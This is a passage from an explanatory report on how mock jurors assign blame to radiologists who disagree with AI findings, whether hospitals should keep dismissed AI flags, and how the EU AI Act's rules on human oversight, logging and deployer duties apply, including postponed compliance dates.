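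| Missed condition | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns, but participants judged it more negligent when the AI had flagged the bleed. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, though, the share who blamed the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University reports that where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share from a half to a third.

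A follow-up experiment tested whether the way radiologists work with the AI affects how jurors judge them. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 11 points either way.

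If the first of two reviews takes place before the AI's answer appears, the radiologist has committed to a judgment before taking a second look. A log could prove that both reviews took place, but it could also show that the radiologist found a bleed and then abandoned that correct finding because the AI reported none. Jurors might judge that more harshly than an ordinary miss. The follow-up also did not establish whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

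These cases were hypothetical, and actual jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together. Still, fear of blame can change decisions without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Albright, an economist, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who followed a recommendation gets less blame if the defendant offends.

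Radiologists could feel pressure to accept an AI's flags. If they expect more blame for a missed cancer than for a false alarm, they may recall flagged women whose chance of cancer is below the programme's break-even point for recall.

### Whether to keep the AI's findings

The mock-jury results bear on a dispute over whether hospitals should keep AI findings in the patient's record, particularly flags that a radiologist dismissed. Opponents argue that a stored flag looks much more convincing once everyone knows the patient had cancer. In Aberdeen, reviewers examined 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged and found 11 cancers. Jurors in a lawsuit over a missed cancer would see the correct flag on that woman's mammogram, but not the hundreds of similar flags on healthy women.

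But if the hospital deletes the AI's findings, it can't check whether its radiologists dismiss the right flags. Anyone who later reads the patient's record also loses information, since a dismissed flag can still indicate a higher risk, as the Norwegian records of human disagreements showed. Deletion might also look like concealment if a patient later sues.

The case for keeping the findings seems stronger, provided the hospital also records how often such flags are wrong. In the mock-jury experiment, disclosing the AI's false alarms reduced blame for the missed bleed to about the level seen when the AI had missed it too. The error rate should come from the same software version and threshold, and preferably from the same kind of flag, such as those that only the AI raised.

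### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring and exam marking. The provisions most relevant to disagreements are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 12 on logs, and Article 26 on the duties of organisations that use the systems.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to look at every case, so it may allow a screening programme to let an AI clear the lowest-scoring mammograms. None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to check whether overrides improve decisions.

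The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a form of believe-the-negative with three parties. The second person adds no protection if they copy the first.

Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. People in those settings may therefore lack this protection, even though a false match could lead to their arrest.

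Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but does not mention committed judgments, overrides or reasons. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the time of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. It need not include what each of them decided, or any searches that failed to find a match. An auditor with only this minimum could not calculate how often the verifiers disagreed with the AI or with each other.

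Organisations must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short to learn the outcome of a screening decision, since in England an interval cancer can appear up to three years later. A hospital that wants to audit its overrides would need to keep its records for several years.

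The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates from which these requirements apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometric identification, hiring and exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older mammography AI without meeting the new requirements, while a public hospital that counts as a public authority would have to meet them by that deadline.

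The rules for medical devices may also become narrower, because the amended Act allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. These include the requirements on logging and human oversight in Articles 12 and 14. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are covered. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep whatever logs the AI produces and assign competent people to oversee it.
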